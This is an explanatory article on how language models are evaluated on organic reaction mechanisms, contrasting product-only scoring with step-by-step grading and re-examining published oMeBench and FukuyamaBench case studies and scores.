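# Correct reaction products reached by implausible mechanisms in language models

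## What does scoring only the product leave out?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text from very large amounts of it. Researchers test such models on chemistry by giving them a reaction's starting materials (the reactants), written as text, and asking what they turn into. Every reaction has a mechanism, the sequence of elementary steps by which the reactants become the products. An intermediate is a species that forms in one step and is used up in a later one. A route is a model's or a person's written, step-by-step account of the mechanism.

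A model sometimes reaches the right product through steps that break the rules of chemistry. Final-answer scoring, which checks only the product, gives that response full marks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *From Answers to States* that most chemistry benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) still work this way, so a correct molecule can hide an impossible bond change.

### Electrons, charges and arrows

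A covalent bond is a pair of electrons that two atoms share. Atoms also hold unshared pairs, called lone pairs. Only the outermost electrons matter here. Carbon has four of them, oxygen six, bromine seven and hydrogen one. Carbon and oxygen have room for eight, a limit chemists call the octet rule. An atom's valence is the number of bonds it forms, normally four for carbon, two for oxygen, and one for hydrogen or bromine. A carbon with five bonds would have ten electrons around it, two more than the octet rule allows.

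Formal charge is a bookkeeping device for tracking who has gained or lost electrons:

formal charge = outer electrons of the free atom − electrons in lone pairs − number of bonds

A carbon with three bonds and no lone pair has a formal charge of 4 − 0 − 3 = +1, and a species containing one is a carbocation. With a lone pair, the same carbon has a formal charge of 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and the species is a carbanion. An oxygen with three bonds and one lone pair has a formal charge of 6 − 2 − 3 = +1, as in an oxonium ion.

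Most reactions in a first organic chemistry course consist of electron pairs changing place. A nucleophile supplies the pair for a new bond, an electrophile accepts it, and a leaving group departs with the pair that used to bind it. In this kind of bond breaking, called heterolytic cleavage, one atom takes both electrons, normally the one that pulls on electrons more strongly. Chemists draw each movement of a pair as a curved arrow. The first rule for these arrows in OpenStax's *Using Curved Arrows in Polar Reaction Mechanisms* is that electrons move from a nucleophilic source to an electrophilic sink. The arrows must also obey the octet rule. Kramer and Lilly, in *Using Curved Arrows in Polar Reaction Mechanisms*, point out that when a new bond forms to a carbon that already has four, an old bond has to break at the same time.

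No reaction step can create or destroy atoms or electrons, so the atoms and the total charge must match on both sides. Text-generating programs have no built-in check for this. Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, tested a small specialised model that writes molecules as text. Although it had been trained on more than a million balanced steps, only 14.3% of its predictions preserved heavy atoms, protons and electrons together.

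### Molecules as text

The usual text format is SMILES. Letters stand for atoms, and neighbouring letters are bonded. SMILES omits hydrogens that only fill an atom's normal valence, so `CCO` is ethanol. Parentheses mark a branch, `=` marks a double bond, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring (`C1CC1` is cyclopropane, a triangle of carbons). Square brackets hold an atom whose charge or hydrogens must be written explicitly, such as `[Br-]` for a bromide ion. A dot separates molecules, and `>>` separates reactants from products.

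Ethanol could equally be `OCC`. Software therefore rewrites each string into one agreed form, the canonical SMILES, before comparing two of them.

### One product, three routes

Tert-butyl bromide is a carbon atom carrying three methyl groups and a bromine. In water it becomes tert-butanol, with hydrogen bromide (`Br`) as the by-product:

`CC(C)(C)Br.O>>CC(C)(C)O.Br`

The accepted mechanism has the name SN1, and JoVE's *SN1 Reaction Mechanism* sets it out in three steps. In SMILES they are:

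1. `CC(C)(C)Br>>C[C+](C)C.[Br-]`
2. `C[C+](C)C.O>>CC(C)(C)[OH2+]`
3. `CC(C)(C)[OH2+].O>>CC(C)(C)O.[OH3+]`

First the carbon–bromine bond undergoes heterolytic cleavage. Bromine leaves with both electrons, and a carbocation remains. This step is slow and sets the pace of the whole reaction. A lone pair on a water molecule then forms a bond to the positive carbon, which gives an oxonium ion, and a second water molecule removes the spare proton. (The bromide and the `[OH3+]` left over are simply hydrogen bromide dissolved in water.)

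Chemists have good reasons to believe this. Tert-butyl bromide reacts with water more than a million times faster than methyl bromide does, according to LibreTexts' *The SN1 Reaction*. If water pushed the bromide out in a single step, the three methyl groups crowding the carbon should make the reaction slower. OpenStax's *Characteristics of the SN1 Reaction* explains that the choice of nucleophile doesn't affect the rate of SN1 reactions, because the nucleophile takes no part in the slow step.

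Now suppose a model leaves out the cleavage and lets water bond to the carbon while the bromine is still there:

1. `CC(C)(C)Br.O>>C[C-](C)(C)(Br)[OH2+]`
2. `C[C-](C)(C)(Br)[OH2+]>>CC(C)(C)[OH2+].[Br-]`
3. `CC(C)(C)[OH2+].O>>CC(C)(C)O.[OH3+]`

After the first step, the central carbon is bonded to three methyl groups, one bromine and one oxygen. These five bonds violate the octet rule, but the atoms and charges balance in every line.

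Another faulty route does break the bond first, but sends the electrons the wrong way:

1. `CC(C)(C)Br>>C[C-](C)C.[Br+]`
2. `C[C-](C)C.O>>CC(C)(C)O.[H-]`
3. `[H-].[Br+]>>Br`

This route reverses the polarity, putting a carbanion where the reaction requires a carbocation. Atoms and charge balance again, and no atom exceeds its octet, but the electrons flow in the wrong direction. The bonding pair ends up on carbon although bromine attracts it more strongly, and the electron-rich carbanion then has to bond to the oxygen of water, which is also electron-rich. A real tert-butyl carbanion in water would pick up a proton and become isobutane, `CC(C)C`, not the product in step 2.

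| Route | First intermediate at the central carbon | Rule broken | Atoms and charge balance? | Final-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | carbocation | none | yes | full marks |
| Cleavage left out | five-bonded carbon | octet rule | yes | full marks |
| Polarity reversed | carbanion | electrons flow from source to sink | yes | full marks |

Simple automatic checks would miss some of these errors. RDKit, the standard open-source chemistry toolkit, cannot read the five-bonded carbon but accepts the carbanion. The "validity" score in *oMeBench*, a benchmark of organic mechanisms (Xu and Zhang, 2025), measures only whether RDKit can read the string. In SMILES, the right intermediate and the one with the reversed charge differ by a single character, `+` or `-`.

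Real models produce routes of this sort. Xu and Zhang print one, ending at vinylcyclopropane, in which their expert found such a reversal. In an older example, from *Beyond Major Product Prediction*, Joung, Fong and colleagues (2024) trained specialised models to predict reactions one step at a time. They tested the models on database entries that resembled the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that uses palladium to join two carbon fragments, but listed no palladium. Two of the models introduced palladium and a hydroxide ion that the input lacked, and arrived at the recorded product. A model that could only rearrange the atoms it was given did not proceed. Product scoring would rank that model last, although its answer is arguably the better one.

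### Three tasks

"The model got the product right" means different things depending on what the question contained.

In plain product prediction, the model receives the reactants, usually with the conditions, and returns a product. A correct prediction is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model could give a mechanism, because the task doesn't ask for one.

In the second task, which oMeBench uses, the model receives the reactants and the product and has to supply the steps between them. A correct product on the last line is almost no evidence that the model can work out the mechanism, because the model can copy the product from the prompt or work backwards from it. The evidence has to come from the intermediates.

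The third task gives the model only the reactants and conditions and asks for both the steps and the product. The model must again predict the product, and the steps are supposed to explain how it forms. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set this task in *Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data* and report product accuracy and pathway accuracy separately, which is necessary to detect a mismatch between the two.

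Some models find the correct mechanism more often when they are told the product, but others do worse. Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, ran both mechanism tasks on problems from a Japanese workbook. They gave credit only for an exact pathway match, meaning that every required intermediate agrees with the benchmark's reference mechanism. On the most basic problem set, Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro scored 22.3% when it had to find the product itself and 44.9% when it was told. GPT-5 went from 10.0% to 21.8%. But Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, fell from 9.8% to 7.7%, and the smaller Qwen3-30B fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. These drops are odd because the easier version contains strictly more information, and they suggest caution about treating the difference between the two tasks as a clean measure of anything.

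Confusing the tasks can also spoil a comparison. Zhang and colleagues test models on oMe-Gold, the 196 literature-checked reactions at the core of oMeBench. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, they report 90.5% validity, 57.8% product accuracy, 37.9% for intermediates and 34.9% for whole pathways. Xu and Zhang report the same four numbers for an older model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, on a version of the task that reveals the product, where 57.8% is the score for correctly labelling the type of each step. The figures for a small Llama model match in the same way. The most likely explanation is that the baseline was copied. If so, the 57.8% is not a product accuracy, and subtracting the pathway score from it does not estimate how many right products came with wrong steps.

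### Why benchmarks came to score products

Models are scored on products alone mostly because products are what the records contain. The large training and test sets come from patents. USPTO-Full holds over a million reactions and Pistachio over 14 million, but neither contains any mechanistic information, as Joung and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. Patent applicants have to describe what to mix and what forms, but they don't have to explain the mechanism.

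There is also no existing archive of mechanisms ready to be digitised. Tavakoli, Chiu and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *RMechDB*, a database of single steps in radical reactions. First, a chemist can confirm a product with routine spectroscopy, but evidence for a single step usually requires quantum-chemical calculation or laborious experiments such as isotopic labelling, and even these rule out alternatives rather than prove a mechanism. Second, chemists have drawn curved arrows since 1922 but have never used them consistently, and the drawings are published as pictures that software cannot easily mine.

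Product records have defects that matter much more when a model must also give the reaction steps. Miller, Dashuta and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction*, sampled 400 entries from the Open Reaction Database, nearly all of them from US patents, and judged 241 unsuitable for mechanistic work. Reactants were missing from 77 entries. A model that predicts only products can still learn from such entries because it only has to match inputs to outputs, but a mechanism that conserves atoms cannot start from an incomplete list of them.

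Researchers have filled the gap by inferring the steps. In the 2024 work, Joung and colleagues wrote rules for the elementary steps of 86 common reaction types and applied them to patent reactions, producing about 5.8 million steps for 1.3 million reactions. Because the rules also generated implausible side branches, the researchers kept only the pathways that led to the recorded product, so the product was again the criterion. The steps follow expert consensus about how such reactions proceed, but they are reconstructions.

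Cost is another reason for scoring only the product. A program can mark a product at almost no cost, and without a chemist, by canonicalising two strings and checking whether they are equal. Marking the steps requires either experts, who are expensive, or another language model as judge, and Guo and colleagues consider such judges unreliable on explanations that read fluently but are chemically invalid. A step can also differ from the reference mechanism and still be reasonable, a difficulty that rarely arises when checking whether the product is tert-butanol.

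### Two claims

Researchers draw two conclusions when models reach the right product by a faulty route, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that product scores overstate how often models reason soundly. This holds if many right products come with bad steps, whatever the cause. The second is that a faulty route reveals pattern matching, in which a model gets its answer by resemblance to known examples without tracking what makes the reaction happen. Xu and Zhang draw the second conclusion when they attribute model predictions mainly to "surface pattern association".

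The tert-butanol routes show only that the first claim could be true. They don't settle the second, because a student who knows that tert-butyl bromide reacts through a carbocation can still write a minus sign where a plus belongs.

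## Was the published example of an impossible route really impossible?

The vinylcyclopropane route, in which an expert found a reversal of polarity, is a published example of a correct product reached by wrong steps. Xu and Zhang use it to illustrate how language models invent inconsistent structures and skip critical steps. But chemists know more than one way to turn this starting material into this product, and the model's route closely follows one of them.

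The starting material is a tosylhydrazone, a type of compound that chemists make from a ketone and a reagent called tosylhydrazine. Here the ketone is cyclopropyl methyl ketone:

`CC(C1CC1)=NNS(=O)(=O)c2ccc(C)cc2>>C=CC1CC1`

Lower-case letters stand for atoms in an aromatic ring, such as benzene. Everything from the sulfur atom onwards is the tosyl group, shortened to Ts below. A base, a substance that removes protons, makes the tosylhydrazone break down. The tosyl group leaves as a sulfinate ion, the two nitrogen atoms leave as nitrogen gas, and vinylcyclopropane remains.

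The prompt included the product, so the model did not have to predict it. The only condition given was the word "Base", with no solvent, temperature or reaction name. The model had to label each step from a fixed list without adding an explanation, so it could not specify which base it had assumed. Xu and Zhang don't name the model in this case study, but the case illustrates their error analysis of Gemini-2.5-Pro, so that model is the most likely source.

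### What the expert objected to

Xu and Zhang describe the reference mechanism in words. A diazonium ion, which has a positively charged N₂ group on carbon, undergoes heterolytic cleavage to leave a carbocation. A base then removes a proton from the carbocation to give the product. These are the closing steps of the Bamford–Stevens reaction in a protic solvent (one that can donate protons, such as an alcohol). The table shows the textbook version of that mechanism next to the model's route, with `#` representing a triple bond.

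| Step | Model's intermediate | Bamford–Stevens intermediate | Expert's view of the model's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CC(C1CC1)=N[N-]Ts` | `CC(C1CC1)=N[N-]Ts` | correct |
| 2 | `[CH2-]C(C1CC1)=N[N-]Ts` | `CC(C1CC1)=[N+]=[N-]` | implausible second loss of a proton |
| 3 | `C=C(C1CC1)N=N` | `CC(C1CC1)[N+]#N` | partial match, wrong charges |
| 4 | `C=[C-]C1CC1` | `C[CH+]C1CC1` | carbanion in place of a carbocation |
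| 5 | `C=CC1CC1` | `C=CC1CC1` | right product, "nonphysical" sequence |

In the Bamford–Stevens column, the base first removes the proton on nitrogen. The sulfinate ion then leaves, producing a diazo compound, a neutral molecule with an N₂ group on carbon. The solvent donates a proton to that carbon, forming the diazonium ion. Nitrogen gas leaves with the bonding pair, and the resulting carbocation loses a proton from its methyl group.

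The model removed a second proton before any group had left, producing a negatively charged carbon where the reference has a positively charged one. The expert concluded that the model had omitted the heterolytic cleavage and did not understand "charge redistribution or intermediate stability".

### The Shapiro reaction

In 1967 Robert Shapiro discovered another way to make alkenes (compounds with a carbon–carbon double bond) from tosylhydrazones. It uses two equivalents of an organolithium reagent, meaning two molecules of it for every molecule of tosylhydrazone. Organolithium reagents, such as butyllithium, are extremely strong bases. The textbook mechanism has five steps:

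1. The first molecule of base removes the proton on nitrogen, giving `CC(C1CC1)=N[N-]Ts`.
2. The second removes a proton from the methyl group, giving `[CH2-]C(C1CC1)=N[N-]Ts`, which has two negative charges.
3. The sulfinate ion leaves and takes one of the charges with it. The electron pair on the CH₂ carbon becomes a carbon–carbon double bond, and the double bond between carbon and nitrogen moves over to join the two nitrogens. This gives `C=C(C1CC1)N=[N-]`, a diazenide ion.
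4. Nitrogen gas leaves, giving the carbanion `C=[C-]C1CC1`, which pairs with lithium in the flask.
5. The chemist adds water, which donates a proton and gives `C=CC1CC1`.

The model's intermediates for steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 match this mechanism exactly and in order. Its intermediate for step 3 lacks the negative charge. The model did not skip a step, so the case is a poor example of step-skipping.

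The carbanion is a real intermediate. Chemists routinely add something other than water at the end, and the carbanion attacks it. Adding carbon dioxide, for example, would give a carboxylic acid, `C=C(C(=O)O)C1CC1`. K. C. Nicolaou's group used this kind of coupling in its synthesis of the cancer drug Taxol.

The mechanism depends on the conditions. Sodium methoxide, a typical base for the Bamford–Stevens reaction, is far too weak to remove the second proton to any useful extent, and an alcohol solvent would immediately protonate a carbanion. With butyllithium under dry conditions, nothing can donate the proton needed to form the diazonium ion. Each mechanism is therefore implausible under the other's conditions, and "Base" could refer to either reagent.

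### Do the objections hold?

The complaint about the second deprotonation is fair if the base is methoxide. If it is butyllithium, the expert has rejected the defining step of the reaction. Xu and Zhang call this step "mechanistically implausible" in the appendix but "redundant", a much milder fault, in the main text's shorter version of the table.

The same appendix comment contains a chemical mistake. The expert says the model should have begun breaking the bond between the two nitrogen atoms at this point, but that bond doesn't break in either mechanism. The nitrogen–sulfur bond breaks first and the carbon–nitrogen bond later, and the two nitrogens leave together as N₂.

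The absence of heterolytic cleavage is true only of the labels. The model filed steps 3 and 4 under "leaving group elimination", although the benchmark's list also offers "heterolytic cleavage". In chemical terms, nitrogen leaves by heterolytic cleavage in both mechanisms:

`CC(C1CC1)[N+]#N>>C[CH+]C1CC1.N#N`

`C=C(C1CC1)N=[N-]>>C=[C-]C1CC1.N#N`

In the first line, from the Bamford–Stevens reaction, the nitrogen takes the bonding pair and leaves a carbocation. In the second, from the Shapiro reaction, the carbon keeps the pair. The outer nitrogen already has a lone pair, which becomes the third bond of N₂ and pushes the carbon–nitrogen bonding pair onto carbon.

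This also answers the objection that the polarity is reversed. In the faulty tert-butanol route, giving the bonding pair to carbon was absurd because bromine had to leave as `[Br+]`, two electrons short of an octet. Here nitrogen leaves as N₂, a very stable molecule with a full octet on each atom. A carbanion is the correct intermediate for the Shapiro reaction, though not for the Bamford–Stevens reaction.

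### The error that remains

The atoms and charges in step 3 do not balance. The intermediate from step 2 has the formula C₁₂H₁₄N₂O₂S and a charge of −2. Losing sulfinate (C₇H₇O₂S, charge −1) should leave C₅H₇N₂ with a charge of −1, but the model's string represents C₅H₈N₂ with no charge.

The extra hydrogen and the missing charge come from a single error. The last nitrogen in `N=N` has no square brackets, so it gains an implicit hydrogen. Writing `[N-]` would have fixed both. The error doesn't carry over to the next string, `C=[C-]C1CC1`, which is what the Shapiro mechanism requires.

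Step 3 is wrong as written, because a Shapiro flask has no proton donor until the chemist adds water. If it had one, a generous reader could say that the intermediate picked up a proton and lost it again. Chemists accept the loss of a proton and then nitrogen from similar neutral molecules in the Wolff–Kishner reduction, another base-driven reaction. The expert was right that the charges in step 3 are off, but the proposed correction, `[N+]=[N-]`, belongs to the diazo compound in the other mechanism.

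### What the cyclopropane ring would do

The starting material also offers a way to compare the mechanisms. It contains a strained three-membered ring, which reacts readily when a neighbouring carbon is short of electrons.

The reference mechanism passes through `C[CH+]C1CC1`, a carbocation whose charged carbon is attached directly to the ring. Such cations are well known for rearranging. The ring can expand to four members or open into a chain, or the solvent can capture the cation before it loses a proton. In water, these outcomes would give the alcohols `CC1CCC1O`, `CC=CCCO` and `CC(O)C1CC1` respectively, so vinylcyclopropane would be one product among several.

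In an aprotic solvent, which cannot donate protons, the diazo compound in the Bamford–Stevens reaction instead loses nitrogen directly and leaves a carbene, a neutral carbon with only two bonds and six outer electrons. A carbene next to a cyclopropane ring tends to expand the ring, which here would give 1-methylcyclobutene, `CC1=CCC1`. This has the same formula as vinylcyclopropane, C₅H₈, but is a different molecule.

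The Shapiro carbanion has a full octet and does not need the ring's electrons, so the ring should survive. The second proton should also come from the methyl group, as in the model's route. Taking the ring's hydrogen instead would lead to a double bond on the three-membered ring and add strain. For this starting material, the route the expert rejected explains the stated product better than the reference does.

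A route that follows an established mechanism apart from one missing charge is weak evidence that the model didn't understand the reaction. It doesn't show that the model did understand, since the model had the correct product and may have recalled a textbook scheme.

### A pyrrole with one carbon too many

Another of Xu and Zhang's cases contains a step that really is impossible. The task was to make a pyrrole, a five-membered aromatic ring with one nitrogen, from an amino ketone and ethyl acetoacetate in acid:

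`C(N)C(=O)c1ccccc1.CCOC(=O)CC(=O)C>>CCOC(=O)c1c(C)Ncc1c2ccccc2`

The benchmark's string writes the ring nitrogen as `N` instead of the standard aromatic form, `[nH]`, and leaves out the two water molecules produced. The reaction is a Knorr pyrrole synthesis. In the usual account, the amine first attacks the ketone of ethyl acetoacetate to form an enamine, which has a nitrogen attached to a carbon–carbon double bond. A carbon of the enamine then attacks the other ketone and closes the ring.

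The model wrote these six intermediates:

| Step | Model's intermediate | Carbon atoms | Ring containing nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CCOC(=O)C(C(=O)C)C(O)(c1ccccc1)CN` | 14 | none |
| 2 | `CCOC(=O)C(=C(c1ccccc1)CN)C(=O)C` | 14 | none |
| 3 | `CCOC(=O)C1=C(c2ccccc2)CNC1(C)O` | 14 | five-membered |
| 4 | `CCOC(=O)C1=C(c2ccccc2)C=NC(C)=C1` | 15 | six-membered |
| 5 | `CCOC(=O)C1=C(C)NC(c2ccccc2)=CC1` | 15 | six-membered |
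| 6 | `CCOC(=O)c1c(C)N=C(c2ccccc2)C=C1` | 15 | six-membered |

The two starting materials contain 14 carbons in total, as does the pyrrole. At step 4, a fifteenth carbon appears and enlarges the ring. Nothing in the flask could supply it, so no choice of acid, solvent or temperature can make this step possible. At step 5, the benzene ring also moves to a different carbon and the molecule gains two hydrogens, although the step is labelled a proton transfer.

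The expert rightly objected to the change in ring size but then wrongly commented on step 6 that "the final structure matches the product". The last string is a pyridine, a six-membered ring with an extra carbon. The mistake is easy to make by eye because both strings begin with `CCOC(=O)c1c(C)N`, but final-answer scoring by a program that compares canonical SMILES would have marked the answer wrong. This case is therefore not an example of a right product reached by a wrong route.

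The expert was also too harsh on the opening steps, calling step 1 "completely illogical" and unconnected to the product. Step 1 forms a carbon–carbon bond that is present in the pyrrole and that the enamine mechanism also forms. The model's route only forms it earlier, before the nitrogen attacks. That order is less likely in acid with a free amine present, but after step 3 the route needed only to remove one molecule of water and move a proton to reach the correct pyrrole.

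Two other case studies contain similar slips. Their final strings differ from the stated products, although the expert marked both "Correct". In one, a proton transfer turns `CC(=[OH+])c1ccccc1O` into `CC(C=O)c1ccccc1O`, which has one more carbon.

### Several mechanisms for one product

An overall equation such as tosylhydrazone to vinylcyclopropane fixes the atoms at the beginning and the end, but not the order in which bonds break. Tosylhydrazones are unusual only in that chemists know which conditions favour which mechanism. For some reactions, chemists have argued for decades about which mechanism operates under a single set of conditions.

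The McFadyen–Stevens reaction, a close relative of the tosylhydrazone reactions, is one example. Hot base turns an acylsulfonylhydrazide into an aldehyde, again with loss of sulfinate and nitrogen. Two groups independently proposed a heterolytic mechanism, in which a hydrogen moves to the neighbouring carbon with its electron pair before the molecule breaks up. Another group proposed that the reaction goes through an acylnitrene, an intermediate whose nitrogen has only six outer electrons. The question is still open. A benchmark that stored either proposal as its reference would mark a model wrong for giving the other.

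The Stevens rearrangement is a more notorious case. Chemists agree that a base first removes a proton from a positively charged nitrogen or sulfur compound, but they have disagreed about how a carbon group then moves from the nitrogen or sulfur to the neighbouring carbon. The group keeps its three-dimensional arrangement, as expected if it moved in a single step. But the rules of orbital symmetry, which govern how electrons can reorganise in such a step, forbid a single-step move that keeps this arrangement. The main alternative is that the bond splits evenly, leaving two radicals, each with one unpaired electron, that recombine before the moving group can turn over. A grader who insisted on heterolytic cleavage, in which one fragment takes both of the bond's electrons, would be taking sides in this dispute.

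A route can also differ from the reference merely because it is less detailed. Another of Xu and Zhang's cases concerns a molecule with two neighbouring carbonyl groups (carbon–oxygen double bonds), which sodium hydroxide converts into a hydroxy acid. The reference has four steps:

1. Hydroxide attacks one of the carbonyl carbons.
2. A ring moves from that carbon to its neighbour.
3. A proton passes from the new acid group to the negatively charged oxygen next door.
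4. The acid group gets a proton back.

Without worked examples in its prompt, the model gave three steps because it merged the second and third. The table includes the rearrangement as the model's second step, labelled "1,2-shift", but has no separate line for moving one proton. Xu and Zhang's caption nevertheless says that the model omitted "the critical rearrangement step".

Dang and colleagues anticipated such differences when they built the FukuyamaBench benchmark from the Japanese workbook. They score only certain checkpoints along a mechanism, such as when a bond forms or breaks between carbon and another heavy atom, and they merge consecutive proton gains and losses. Under those rules, the difference in the hydroxy-acid case would probably disappear. The Shapiro and Bamford–Stevens reactions would still differ, because a carbanion and a carbocation are different intermediates at any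 level of detail.

### How reliable are the references?

Xu and Zhang took the reactions in oMe-Gold from textbooks and databases and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to extract them. Human experts then had to correct 189 of the 196 entries, or 96%. That figure measures the quality of the raw extraction. It doesn't measure how many errors remained after correction, but it does show how much the dataset depended on the experts.

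The annotators were four chemistry students. Two had won gold medals at the Chemistry Olympiad, and the other two first prizes in regional competitions. Two of them annotated each reaction independently, and a third helped resolve disagreements. Their chance-corrected agreement on reaction types was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But that score measures whether they chose the same labels, not whether the mechanism was right for the stated conditions. Two annotators who had both learned the Bamford–Stevens mechanism would agree on the vinylcyclopropane case even if it was wrong for those conditions.

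The annotators also helped draft the case studies and sort the models' errors into categories, so the mistakes in the published comments are a reason for some caution about Xu and Zhang's error statistics too. However, a few case studies are too small a sample to estimate how often such mistakes occur.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the explanations in the dataset. In the template for the Nazarov reaction, which closes a five-membered ring, the explanation for one proton loss is that it "restores aromatic conjugation", but the ring is not aromatic before or after that step. In the full worked example of the same reaction, the structures are sound and every step conserves atoms and charge.

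Dang and colleagues had similar trouble extracting mechanisms by machine. They gave Gemini the reactants, products, conditions and a picture of the correct mechanism, and asked it only to transcribe the picture.

| FukuyamaBench problem set | Correctly transcribed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A, fundamental | 63 of 78 | 81% |
| B, around graduate level | 76 of 131 | 58% |
| C, from research laboratories | 34 of 110 | 31% |

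Experts reviewed and corrected the results. Even when given the answer, the model failed on almost half of the 319 problems, and it did worst on the hardest ones. Any benchmark built from machine transcriptions without a thorough human check would contain many false references.

Other benchmarks have faulty structures as well. Dang and colleagues report that many SMILES strings were incorrect in ChemCoTBench, which tests mechanisms through multiple-choice questions. Their example is a common palladium catalyst in which four phosphorus atoms surround the metal. In the benchmark's string, each phosphorus has a hydrogen that is absent from the real catalyst. Someone probably wrote the links between phosphorus and palladium as ordinary single bonds, and software then added hydrogens to make up the valence. A check with RDKit could miss this kind of error because the string is still readable.

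### Telling impossible from different

Violations of conservation or valence are the only errors a grader can identify without knowing the reaction conditions. The extra carbon in the pyrrole case violates conservation, and the five-bonded carbon in the faulty tert-butanol route violates valence. A program can find such errors if the route lists every species. FukuyamaBench meets that requirement, since Dang and colleagues used RDKit to check that each reference step conserves atoms and electrons. They list oMe-Gold as lacking such conservation. The oMe-Gold format records one intermediate per step and omits what leaves, so even a correct Shapiro route would appear to lose a tosyl group. A program could still flag atoms that appear without a source.

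A failed balance can also come from a notation error. In one of Xu and Zhang's cases, the model wrote `CO[C+]Cl` instead of `CO[CH+]Cl`, leaving out the hydrogen, a mistake the expert said it often makes. The steps that follow help distinguish a notation error from a chemical one. In the vinylcyclopropane route, the charge is missing from one string and the next is correct, whereas the extra carbon in the pyrrole route stays until the end and the later structures depend on it.

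Rejecting a route that balances, such as the tert-butanol route with reversed polarity, requires judging whether it is energetically feasible, which depends on the conditions. For example, the second deprotonation in the vinylcyclopropane route would not work with methoxide but is routine with butyllithium.

When several mechanisms are reasonable, comparing a route with a single reference can show only that it is different. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may give too little credit to plausible alternatives, and checking the reference for conservation doesn't solve that problem. A benchmark could store more than one accepted mechanism or describe the conditions fully enough to exclude the others. If the vinylcyclopropane example had specified "butyllithium, then water" instead of "Base", the model's route would have been the expected answer, apart from one missing charge.

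## How well do models do when every step is scored?

oMeBench and FukuyamaBench both compare a model's route with a reference mechanism, but they mark it very differently. On oMeBench, which gives credit step by step, the best model earned 47.6% of the marks in results from about May 2026. On FukuyamaBench, which requires an exact pathway match, the best model in July 2026 solved 22.3% of the most basic problems when it also had to find the product.

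### How oMeBench marks a route

The 196 reference mechanisms contain 858 steps, a little over four per reaction. The annotators rated about 20% of the reactions easy, 70% medium and 10% hard. Besides the reaction itself, the prompt contains one worked example. For every step the model returns a label, such as "nucleophilic addition", and the SMILES of the molecule that the step produces. Xu and Zhang compute four scores from this answer:

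- Validity is the share of the model's strings that RDKit can parse.
- Step-type accuracy is the share of reference steps for which the model gave the right label.
- The total score is the weighted share of reference steps for which both the label and the molecule are exactly right.
- The partial score also gives some credit for a similar molecule, provided the label is right.

As a formula, with one term for each reference step:

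total score = sum of weight × (1 if the label matches, otherwise 0) × (1 if the molecule matches, otherwise 0)

The partial score replaces the last factor with a similarity between 0 and 1. To calculate it, software breaks both molecules into small fragments and divides the number they share by the number of distinct fragments across both. A similarity below 0.6 counts as zero.

A model may write more or fewer steps than the reference contains, so the program first matches the steps using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a method from biology for lining up two sequences. Going through both lists in order, the program can pair two steps, skip a reference step or skip one of the model's steps, and it chooses the combination with the highest total score. A skipped reference step scores zero. Skipping one of the model's steps subtracts one millionth, which only breaks ties. Xu and Zhang want to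 avoid penalizing harmless extra steps, such as a proton coming off and going straight back on. But under the same rule, an impossible extra step also goes almost unpenalized, as long as the right steps appear in the right order.

Xu and Zhang weight each step by its type. A proton transfer starts at 1.0, an addition at 2.0, a rearrangement at 3.5, and a pericyclic step, in which several bonds change together around a ring of atoms, at 4.0. They then adjust for the subtype, add a bonus for closing a ring, reduce the last step's weight by 10% and scale the weights to add up to 1.

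Their entry for the Nazarov reaction looks like this:

| Step | Label | Molecule after the step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acid–base proton transfer | `C(C)=CC(=[OH+])C=CC` | 0.1020 |
| 2 | electrocyclization | `C1(=CC(C([CH+]1)C)C)O` | 0.5714 |
| 3 | proton elimination | `C1(=CC(C(=C1)C)C)O` | 0.2449 |
| 4 | acid–base proton transfer | `CC1=CC(=O)CC1(C)` | 0.0816 |

An acid first protonates the oxygen. The two ends of a five-carbon stretch then join in the pericyclic step to form the ring. The ring loses a proton, and another proton moves from oxygen to carbon to give the product.

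If a model leaves out the ring closure and gets everything else right, its total score is 0.1020 + 0.2449 + 0.0816 = 0.4285, or about 43%. Step-type accuracy is 75% because three of the four labels match, and validity is 100%. Final-answer scoring would also give 100% because the last string is the product.

A model that draws the ring correctly but labels the step a "nucleophilic addition" also scores 43%, because a wrong label cancels the credit for the structure. A model that only copies the product from the prompt and labels the step a proton transfer scores 8%.

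Three experts set the weights by judgement, and the published rules don't quite reproduce them. For the Nazarov entry, the rules give weights of 0.11, 0.54, 0.25 and 0.10, which would change the 43% to 46%. With only 196 reactions, a gap of two or three points between models means little.

### Scores from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Xu and Zhang tested the first three models in this table in 2025 and added the others in a revision around May 2026. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give the total score.

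| Model | Validity | Step type | All reactions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 51.9 | 23.6 | 42.5 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 57.8 | 34.9 | 56.5 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 53.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.0 | 61.6 | 41.4 | 60.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 42.6 | 59.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 71.5 | 32.6 |

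Software could read 84% of the strings GPT-4o wrote, but the model earned only 4% of the marks, so a readable string is weak evidence of a correct answer. By 2026 the leading models almost never wrote an unreadable string. The marks they still lose are for structures or labels that differ from the reference.

Models have improved quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.6% on the hard reactions, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on the medium ones (32.4%), although the hard group contains only about 20 reactions. Models released after May 2026 probably score higher.

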